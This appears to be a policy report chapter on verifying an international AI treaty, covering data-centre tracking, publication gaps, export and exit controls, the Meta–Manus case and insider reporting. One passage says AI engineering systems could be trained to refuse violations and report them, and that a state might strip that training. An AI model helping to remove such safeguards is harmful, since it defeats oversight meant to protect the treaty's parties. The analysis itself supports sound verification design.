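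American permits add detail that is often missing in China. A company that installs diesel generators usually needs an air quality permit, and the application may give the number and power of the generators, the site layout and the owner's name. Epoch estimated the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from six sources, including company statements, cooling equipment and chip numbers. The results ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. Epoch expects its estimates of computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. It has made larger errors, such as when its researchers misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

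Finding every site is much harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites in September 2026, according to *AI data centers*. By 3 December, the database included about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller data centres, or in buildings without obvious external cooling. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

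Chinese announcements suggest how many sites there are to check. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a joint report by an intelligence company and an American think tank, cites a Chinese institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. The report identified 856 organisations involved in the expansion. Even when a site is known, it may be unclear who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

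### When scientists stop publishing

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to read foreign journals. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing new on nuclear fission from the leading American and British scientists. He concluded that the work had become secret because their governments were trying to build a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

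Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun keeping papers on fission out of the journals in 1940. His inference was strong because fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and nearly everyone who worked on it stopped publishing at about the same time. War had interrupted some research, but that could hardly explain why one promising subject had disappeared from the journals. His letter may have mattered less than it seems, though, because Soviet spies had obtained British documents about the bomb in 1941.

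AI companies often have a commercial reason to stop publishing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and training compute, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025, Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Suppose two of 100 laboratories join a secret government project and stop publishing, while 30 of the other 98 stop to protect their products. Only two of the 32 laboratories that stopped publishing, or about 6%, would be in the secret project.

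If an agreement required laboratories to publish, a failure to publish could be stronger evidence of secret work. In an invented example, two of 100 laboratories belong to a secret project and publish nothing. If only two of the other 98 also published nothing, half of the laboratories without publications would be in the project. A government could still have its scientists publish minor results as cover, which would take time but little skill.

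An analyst may learn more from individual names than from a whole company's output. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If ten of DeepSeek's core group of 31 were missing from its next paper and had not appeared at another employer, an analyst could reasonably ask what they were working on. They might have fallen ill, left to start a company or moved to a product team, so their absence would only be a reason to look further. Companies can also stop listing contributors.

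### Records that are harder to reach

Some of the best sources have become less accessible. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign universities from parts of its collection, including dissertations and conference proceedings. Dissertations are especially useful because they name the student's supervisor and often describe methods at greater length than papers. LinkedIn closed its Chinese networking site in 2021 and its replacement, a jobs app, in 2023, so foreign analysts have fewer profiles of engineers who have never left China.

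Analysts' own work can also cause sources to disappear. In 2018, after American officials began investigating members of the Thousand Talents Plan, Chinese institutions removed mentions of it from public websites. A treaty could have the same effect if governments used job notices or author lists to accuse each other of cheating. Companies would write vaguer notices and list fewer authors.

Even complete databases would miss private conversations. They could show that two engineers had once worked together, but not what one told the other.

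### How much weight to give open sources

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source intelligence as supplements to their main methods. They define supplements as methods that can't complete any of the main checks, or that a state could clearly evade even if the Verifier used them well. For example, a state could hide a data centre from satellites. Analysts might notice the economic or military effects of a forbidden model, but perhaps only after it had done harm. They would also struggle to tell whether a permitted model had caused those effects.

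The label is fair if the aim is to prove that a state has complied. Horinger shows why, since even a careful estimate can't rule out a forbidden project inside a known building. But open sources can sometimes find an undeclared data centre, which the devices that Baker and colleagues would attach to chips can't do. Open sources may also make hiding harder. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that hides a data centre underwater may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and that company's employees could talk.

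*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), argues for using images as an independent check in future AI agreements. It describes xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image in October showed 12. This was an easy case because the turbines stood in the open and campaigners were free to fly over them. FAS finds satellite images poorly suited to discovering unknown sites or following what happens inside finished ones.

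Public evidence also has a political advantage. A government reluctant to reveal secret intelligence, as with challenge inspections of chemical sites, can still show anyone a commercial satellite image, and other governments can buy their own image of the same place.

Several weak sources can also be stronger together. If images, procurement notices, job notices and company filings each had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden data centre, and these chances were independent, at least one would succeed 76% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a careful government would try to defeat all four at once. Still, it would have to hide the purchases, the recruitment and the building work, and one mistake could justify an inspection. Negotiators could therefore let a party request an inspection on published evidence alone, and set a deadline of days for the other side to answer.

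## What do governments record and restrict, and with what effect?

Governments hold records that outside analysts can't read, such as licence applications, investment filings and travel approvals. They created most of these to keep technology from leaving the country, not to reassure a rival, but a Verifier could still learn from them. The restrictions that generate these records also affect how long a violation takes and how soon others notice it.

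### Deemed exports

American law counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, under *§ 734.13 Export* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. This is called a "deemed export" because the law treats the technology as having gone to that person's own country. A release can consist of showing someone a specification, discussing it, or training them on controlled equipment, according to *Deemed Export*, a guide from SLAC, a national laboratory in California. According to University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

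An employer who needs a licence must tell the government in advance who will learn what. Few other official records come as close to what a Verifier would want, but hardly any AI exchange requires such a licence.

American citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt from the rule, so it stops covering engineers once they become permanent residents. The regulations also exclude published information, which is anything the public can get and pass on without limits. Fundamental research is excluded too, if scientists in the field would ordinarily publish the results and the researchers have not agreed to secrecy for commercial or security reasons. Most university work on AI qualifies. A company's secret training method does not, but the rule applies only to technology on the control lists. Those lists cover advanced chips and the machines that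 make them, but few methods for training language models.

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies stopped requiring licences to release certain advanced computing and chip-making technology to Chinese nationals in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

| Exchange in the United States | Deemed-export licence? | Why |
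|---|---|---|
| A Chinese doctoral student learns a method that the group will publish | No | Fundamental research |
| A visitor hears a talk at an open conference | No | Published |
| A permanent resident reads a company's secret training code | No | Exempt person |
| A Chinese engineer on a work visa reads the same code | Usually not | Seldom on the control lists |
| The same engineer studies the design of an advanced AI chip | Often not | The 2022 exclusion |
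| The same engineer studies controlled radar technology | Yes | Listed, with no exemption |

Nobody has measured what share of AI exchange these exemptions leave unrecorded, but by number it must be nearly all. The Commerce Department's inspector general counted 17,801 approved licence applications for exports to China over the five years to September 2022, or about 3,600 a year. Even if all of them had concerned AI, the yearly figure would be lower than the number of papers that a single conference, NeurIPS, accepted in 2025. The share by importance is harder to judge, but it is probably high too, because secret training methods seldom need a licence either.

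The licence files are also a biased sample. An application took 79 days on average in fiscal 2022, and companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal, as CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* points out. The files therefore omit transfers that companies abandoned and any they made illegally.

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign researchers and postgraduate students to get a certificate before they arrive if they plan to work on sensitive subjects, including AI. Applicants describe their research and name its funders. Citizens of the United States, Japan, the European Union and some other countries are exempt. The Guardian reported in 2023 that refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 1,104 in 2022. The scheme gives Britain a better record than the United States has of who came to study what.

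### Investment going in and out

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies. A 2018 law also lets it review some small stakes in companies that work on critical technology, and requires investors to file certain deals in advance (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). The law closed much of the gap that had worried Brown and Singh. A filing identifies the investor and the rights that come with the investment.

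The American rules on outbound investment may be more useful to a Verifier, because they produce information about the other country's developers. Under a Treasury rule in force since January 2025, Americans may not invest in a Chinese developer of an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as the cap in the earlier examples. They must report investments in developers of systems trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. American investors therefore have to ask how much compute a Chinese company used, and the Treasury receives some of this information.

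Nobody designed these reporting rules for verification, and they would serve it poorly. The company has a reason to give a low figure, and the investor has little reason to doubt it. A laboratory funded entirely with Chinese money never appears in the reports. Investors report deals below the upper threshold, but the ban keeps them from making deals above it, so there is no record where an agreement would most need one. A government that wants information would do better to require reports than to prohibit deals.

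In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and extended it to more countries and technologies. The Treasury has until about March 2027 to issue the new regulations.

### China's exit rules

A regulation on exit and entry from the State Council, China's cabinet, came into force on 15 September 2026. Under Article 4, translated beside the Chinese text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken technology export rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The article sets no limit on the length of this ban, though it limits bans for two other kinds of offence to between six months and three years.

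Article 6 requires officials to give the person, in writing, the facts, the reasons and a way to appeal. They don't have to if this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Some people may therefore discover a ban only at the airport, and outsiders can't count the bans from published decisions.

Prior (2026) writes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that the restrictions specifically target specialists in batteries, rare earths and AI, but Article 4 names no industry. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the article more narrowly. In their view, an exit ban requires a violation, officials may not impose one just because of someone's job or employer, and the regulation creates no new system of exit approvals. Their reading fits the wording better, but the limit it sets may be weak in practice. Song and Guan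 ask whether a conversation abroad, or remote access to a company's files, could count as a transfer of controlled technology.

Companies may hold the most detailed records that the regulation produces. Song and Guan advise technology firms to review, before key staff travel, what those staff will disclose, put the limits in writing, and keep the file. A Verifier with a right to inspect companies could ask for these files. They would cover far fewer journeys than the border records. China Daily's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) reports that China recorded more than 697 million exits and entries in 2025, which is about 1.9 million a day.

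### Travel approvals for AI staff

The travel approvals reported at private AI companies are separate from the regulation and began before it. The first report, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), appeared on 26 May and cited unnamed people who said that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The full text, in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), adds that officials choose people individually, by their importance to the country and not only by rank or employer. Before that, some engineers had to report their trips but did not need permission. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that top researchers at several companies have also had to hand their passports to their employers.

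On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, noted in its summary of the report that the rule was not a blanket ban and that nobody outside knew how many families it covered. Two of Bloomberg's sources said officials had already told several specialists about the rule, according to Internetua, a Ukrainian site.

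The evidence is good but narrow. Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, Reuters could not immediately verify the May report, and the Chinese ministry that Bloomberg asked did not respond. No published rule explains the approvals, and they are hard to reconcile with Song and Guan's view that a job alone can't justify an exit ban. But Beijing has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and executives at state firms, and rare-earth specialists have recently faced even stricter controls. Asia Times reports that, in some areas, these specialists are barred from joining a similar foreign company for three years after leaving their job, and employees in key posts must report their children's plans to study abroad.

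Chinese officials are reportedly building a list of the people who matter most to the country's AI. The list would be extremely useful to a Verifier, but also to a foreign recruiter, which is one reason Beijing is unlikely to show it to anyone.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Two Chinese founders started it in Beijing and moved its headquarters to Singapore in June 2025, partly to get around American investment restrictions, according to Prior. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. The sale closed early in 2026.

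China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's acquisition of Manus in January. In March, officials called the two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving, Quartz (2026) reports, citing Reuters. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal. The commission had never publicly used this power before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*.

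The order is one sentence long and gives no reasons, but lawyers have offered two plausible guesses about what officials intended. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, infers that they were worried about losing technology, data and skilled people, and that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese law. The American law firm O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, perhaps to reach the Chinese business behind the foreign company.

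By then former Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore office, and Meta had built Manus's technology into its own products (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems. Press reports differed on the price of a buyback. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders sought $1 billion, while *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) described a $2 billion plan by early investors. On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again, under its founders.

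Beijing could reverse the company's change of ownership, and Meta could return files and accounts, but Meta's engineers would still have what they had learned from months of working beside the people who built the product. A Chinese security review can take 105 working days, about five months, before any extension. Engineers can share know-how much faster than that, so a review protects it only if it finishes before the teams start working together.

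The case also shows that restrictions can move an exchange without stopping it. American rules on investment in China helped push Manus to Singapore, where neither the American nor the Chinese government had a full view of it.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and other threats that it linked to the Chinese government. The security case for the programme was serious, and by 2020 the FBI said it was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. Some of the prosecutions were strong, including that of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, who received a 20-year sentence for trying to steal secrets about jet engines.

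Most of the cases were about something else. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), writing in MIT Technology Review, identified 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned academics accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions, and several of those collapsed. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then. (The low conviction rate is partly because many defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.)

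Universities also acted without prosecutors. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, raised concerns with around 100 institutions about scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists involved had lost their jobs.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven the prosecutions, but that grouping the cases under one name had fed a perception of bias.

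In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) used publication records to count scientists of Chinese descent who gave up an American affiliation for a foreign one. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The share going to China, including Hong Kong, rose from 48% to 67%, so moves there increased from about 430 to about 1,760 a year. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 42% said they were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the United States.

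Fear seems to have been widespread, and scientists do seem to have left, but these figures can't establish how many left because of the initiative. The number of Chinese scientists in the United States grew over the decade, Chinese universities offered better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted 2021. An advocacy group helped to distribute the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer it. The figures also cover all of science, not just AI. Few of the elite AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed left the United States, although the six years of their study included most of the initiative.

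The programme may have harmed record-keeping even after it ended. Many of the cases concerned forms on which scientists had to list foreign positions and grants. Researchers who have watched colleagues lose their jobs over such a form have reason to avoid contacts they would need to report, or to keep them informal. Officials then learn less from the forms about what is going on.

### More time to build, more time to detect

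Restrictions help an agreement if they lengthen B, the time a violator needs, by more than they lengthen D, the time others need to find out. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises B from 12 months to 14.9. If detection takes six months and a response takes five, the warning margin rises from 1 month to 3.9. But if the same restrictions cut off so many contacts that detection takes nine months, the margin falls to 0.9 months, slightly below the original 1 month.

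Entry and exit controls have different effects. The United States lengthens the time a Chinese violator would need when it keeps knowledge from Chinese engineers. China's restrictions on its own engineers leaving mainly protect Chinese methods from foreigners. A secret Chinese project would lose little apart from what its staff might have learned at conferences, but outsiders would lose the chance to talk to those staff. China's exit controls are therefore likely to make Chinese compliance harder to verify, whatever their purpose. American exit controls on researchers would likely make American compliance harder to verify for the same reason.

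Vladimir Pasechnik, who revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected during an official trip to Paris. If the Soviet government had kept him at home, the West might have learned of the programme years later. Requiring approval for family travel also makes defection harder, because an engineer who can travel only while a spouse and children stay behind has much more to lose by speaking.

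It is less certain how far restrictions drive exchange into unrecorded forms. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious Chinese engineers may go abroad earlier, before officials consider them important enough to control. They would then take less knowledge out of China and be harder for either government to identify. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by Prior, thinks the fear of an indefinite ban may also stop people from taking jobs overseas. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has yet published counts that show which is larger.

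Some controls are still reasonable on security grounds. A government that suspects its rival of running a secret programme would be foolish to train that programme's staff, and the charges against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer accused of taking AI secrets, show that the fear has some basis. The security argument is strongest for narrow controls on people with access to a few protected systems. Controls on a whole nationality or profession affect many more innocent people and cut off more of the contacts that help detect secret programmes.

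### What a state would show a rival

All these records are national. American law keeps export licence applications confidential. It allows CFIUS to share information for security reasons with allied and partner governments, which do not include China. Chinese officials may withhold the reasons for an exit ban even from the person banned. A rival could also exploit what it learned from each file, such as which engineers to recruit or which technology a company considers secret.

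The Chinese and American governments would not have to exchange much information to check each other's declarations about travel. An engineer who flies from Beijing to San Francisco passes through Chinese exit control and American entry control, so each government already has a record of the trip and could check the other's declaration against it. Neither government can see what the engineer does after going home.

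States might also exchange yearly totals. China, for example, could declare how many AI specialists needed approval to travel. If the number rose from 200 to 600, other governments could ask whether a new project explained the rise, though it might only mean that officials had become more anxious about leaks. The United States could declare how many deemed-export licences it issued for each technology. The totals would not identify individuals, but neither country could check the other's without seeing the files behind them.

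It is easier to imagine governments sharing records when both want to stop the same traffic. Internetua reports that in September China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some contained users' names, email addresses and company information. The American government objects to such traffic as possible distillation, while the Chinese regulator worries about personal data reaching a foreign company. Anthropic's logs would cover the requests it received, and the regulator's findings would cover the same requests as the Chinese companies sent them. Each government could therefore check one record against the other, if Beijing were willing to disclose what its companies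 had done.

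## Can reporting by and about researchers fill the gap?

The people who build AI know things that no licence file or border record contains, such as a project's real purpose. Personnel-based verification checks compliance by asking these people what they have seen or by recording where they work. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe are of this kind: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. States could start using these methods long before anyone finishes designing secure chips. The methods work because it is hard to stop a large group from talking, so they work less well when the group is small.

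Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on restricted research, meaning research that an agreement prohibits. Eight target covert projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, and five check how declared chips are used. The other three are meant to stop dangerous methods and models from spreading, which Scher accepts is not verification in the usual sense. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding covert projects, and automated checks of code and chip use to be best at monitoring declared organisations.

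### Whistleblowers and interviews

A whistleblower needs a safe way to reach the Verifier. An encrypted message may not be safe in a state that watches its engineers closely, because the state may have tampered with the computer or put a camera in the room. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the Verifier guards. Every visit lasts the same time, so an employer can't tell from its length who reported something.

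An employee may have useful information without knowing about any violation. Suppose an engineer knows only that her team trained a large model in March. During her visit, she reads the parts of her employer's declaration that concern her work, on a screen that neither side's representative can see. If it lists the chips used for that training as processing customers' questions in March, she has found a false entry.

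Rewards could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. To discourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms a report. But a state may feel that others are paying its citizens to betray it, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty behind Scher's catalogue. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treats retaliation as a violation in itself.

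Whistleblower protection is weak even in the United States. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. California has since passed a law that protects some AI whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A treaty would partly solve the problem if states wrote its limits into their own laws, because a secret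 training run would then be an offence that an employee could report.

The Verifier chooses whom to interview and looks for answers that don't match. Interviewees can agree on a false story but may struggle to keep it consistent under questioning. The draft treaty lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, much as a host official sits in on interviews at chemical plants. An official in the room may protect the researcher from a bullying inspector, but also makes it much harder for the researcher to admit anything. Supervised interviews are therefore better for comparing accounts, while researchers can more easily report a violation in a private visit.

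The number of people who could report a violation depends on the violation. Only a few engineers and officials may know about a false entry in a declared data centre's log. Many more would know about the 20,000 chips in the mine, including builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants. They may not know what the chips compute, but a Verifier looking for undeclared sites doesn't need that information.

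A state that wanted to defeat the monitoring devices on its chips would need specialists in hardware security, who are rare. Academics interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that there are 100 to 200 in the United States and at least 200 in Europe. The Verifier could offer most of them a private meeting.

### Attestations, auditors and research plans

An attestation is a signed statement that an organisation is doing no restricted research and plans none. Scher suggests collecting them from at least five employees in different divisions. The idea is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which American chief executives must personally certify their companies' accounts and can face criminal penalties if these are false. If 10% of a laboratory's staff know about a violation and the Verifier picks five signatories at random, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them knows and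 has to lie in writing. But if the laboratory picks them, it can choose five who don't know. Scher expects attestations to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

Resident auditors work inside an organisation full-time, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI companies have allowed less access than this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, because it could help other developers. The researchers had at least seen that evidence, and were free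 to publish their main conclusions about risk. An auditor from a rival state would probably see much less, because some of those other developers are in that state.

The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), by the same journalists, describes a November report for California's governor that also proposed independent monitors for laboratories. These auditors and monitors would give a foreign government some evidence of compliance only if it trusted them or could send its own people to work alongside them.

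Registering research plans mainly prevents accidental violations. A laboratory describes a project before starting it, and the Verifier decides whether the rules allow it. A laboratory that runs an unregistered project can't easily claim that it misunderstood the rules. But nobody can reliably predict what AI research will lead to, so the Verifier will sometimes approve a project that produces a forbidden method.

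Review before publication could catch such a method before it spreads. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a precedent, since it allows the American government to stop the publication of patent applications that affect national security. But outside analysts would lose some of the papers they use to follow a laboratory's work.

The table separates the violations that each mechanism could detect from the lawful transfers it could reveal.

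| Mechanism | Violations | Lawful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Hidden sites, false declarations, secret projects | Few, because there is no offence to report |
| Interviews | Work that doesn't match a declaration | Where someone learned a method, if the rules allow the question |
| Attestations | Violations that a signatory refuses to deny | None |
| Resident auditors | Restricted research at declared laboratories | New staff and the methods they bring |
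| Registered research plans | Restricted projects proposed by mistake | Foreign partners, if the form asks about them |
| Review before publication | Restricted results that someone tries to publish | Methods that are about to become public |
| Records of where researchers work | Almost none directly | Job moves, but not what people passed on |

### How many people would have to keep the secret

Scher estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of relevant researchers. For the lower end, Scher and colleagues added up the people named as contributors to six models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3. They raised the total from 2,708 to about 5,000 to allow for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that don't publish full lists. The leading AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, many of whom have never worked on a frontier model. The group that matters most may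 be tiny, since David Luan, the head of an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget.

A single project involves fewer people than the whole field. Of the 287 people credited on GPT-4, OpenAI listed 85 as core contributors. Meta listed 222 of 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 712 of 1,254 for Gemini. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies didn't define a core contributor in the same way, so the numbers are a rough historical guide to team size.

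Suppose *n* people know about a violation and each has a probability *p* of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 95% with 300 insiders, 57% with 85, and 18% with 20. A large project is therefore hard to keep secret even if almost everyone in it is loyal.

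The report also has to arrive in time. In the earlier example, a violator needed eight months and a response took five, so others had to learn of the violation within the first three. If an insider who reports is equally likely to do so at any point in the eight months, the chance of a timely report falls to 68% with 300 insiders and 7% with 20.

### Why insiders don't decide independently

The formula is too optimistic because the same things influence everyone in a project. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of assembling a team so loyal that nobody will report, and otherwise each member has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per member is still 1%, but 300 insiders now give only a 50% chance of a report, and adding more people can't raise it further.

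If the government punishes one suspected informant, or that person's family, fear makes everyone else less likely to talk. Some may also keep quiet because they expect a braver colleague to report.

Selection may matter most. A government would staff a secret project with people it trusted rather than a random sample of its engineers, divide the work so that few of them understood its purpose, and watch them. A ban could strengthen this effect, because the few who carried on with the research would be the ones least likely to report it. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law.

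The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how wrong the formula can be. It employed tens of thousands of people, so a 1% chance of each one reporting it would have made an early report practically certain. But Vladimir Pasechnik didn't defect until 14 years after the treaty took effect. Many employees probably didn't know what their work was for, and those who did had few safe ways to reach a foreign government. Regular private visits would have given them one, so negotiators have good reason to insist on them.

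### What automated research does to the number

AI systems now do part of the work that would otherwise require more people, though people still decide which research to pursue. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of building an automated researcher by March 2028. In OpenAI's November measurements, its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

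Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter in mid-2026 as they had averaged from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how the researchers analysed the tests. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already met that threshold.

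None of this establishes how many people a secret project would need. If AI halved a team of 300, the chance of a report would fall from 95% to 78%. An eightfold cut, which would be a reasonable guess only if writing code were the whole job, would leave 38 people and a 32% chance. Still, the number of people needed is clearly falling, and a project planned for 2028 may need far fewer researchers than one started today.

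Other witnesses will be harder to replace, because someone still has to order the project, pay for it, and build and maintain the data centre. Whistleblowing may therefore remain useful for finding hidden sites even after it becomes much less useful for finding forbidden work inside declared ones. Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator would then need people to remove that training, and those people could report the violation. But a government that has the model's parameters might need only a handful of trusted staff to do this.

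### A minimal register of job moves

Whistleblowers won't report lawful transfers, so a Verifier would need records to learn about them. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the employment of people who have worked on restricted or related topics. Their precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A lighter version for AI could collect totals instead of names.

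1. **Who reports.** Employers report, and individuals don't have to. The duty applies to any organisation that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or has the chips to do so within 90 days, which means about 3,200 H100s.
2. **Whom they count.** They count only staff who have had access to unpublished methods for training frontier models in the past two years.
3. **What they report.** Every quarter they state how many of these people joined or left, what kind of work they did, and the country of their previous or next job, if known. They leave out nationality, birthplace and family. Names stay with the employer.
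4. **Who receives it.** A national agency checks the totals against employers' records and sends them to the treaty's technical body, which compares the countries' reports.
5. **What triggers a question.** The technical body asks for an explanation if an employer hires five or more of these people from abroad within six months, or if two countries' totals for the same route differ by at least five. The question goes to the employer or the government, never to the person who moved.

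Suppose American employers report 12 departures to China, while Chinese employers report 7 arrivals from the United States. The other five people may be teaching or working at start-ups too small to report, or they may have joined an undeclared project.

A cluster of hires would not be evidence of a violation either, but it would show the other parties that an employer may now need less time to build a forbidden model. They could then plan to detect and respond to a violation sooner. The register's main use is to help them estimate B, the time a violator needs.

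The register would still miss most lawful spread. It would leave out papers, students, conferences and released models, and people like most of DeepSeek's authors, who seem never to have worked outside China. A government could also recruit through a company below the threshold.

### Objections to the register

False alarms should be fewer than in screening individuals, where most of the people flagged turned out to be innocent. Suppose 100 employers each hire an average of one covered person from abroad every six months, and the moves are independent. Any one employer then has a 0.37% chance of hiring five or more in a given half-year, so a threshold of five would produce fewer than one false alarm a year across all 100. A threshold of three would produce about 16. The real numbers would be higher because people often follow colleagues to a new employer, as with the roughly 30 specialists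 who went from ByteDance's Seed to Tencent. Most questions would therefore have an innocent answer, such as a new office opening.

Privacy is harder to protect, because when a register covers only about 5,000 people, even a total can identify someone. If a total showed that one specialist in chip networks moved from Canada to Singapore in the spring, her colleagues would know who she was. The technical body could combine small numbers into regional totals, but this would remove some of the detail that makes the register useful. Employees should also be able to see and correct what their employer has recorded about them, and employers should delete the records after a few years.

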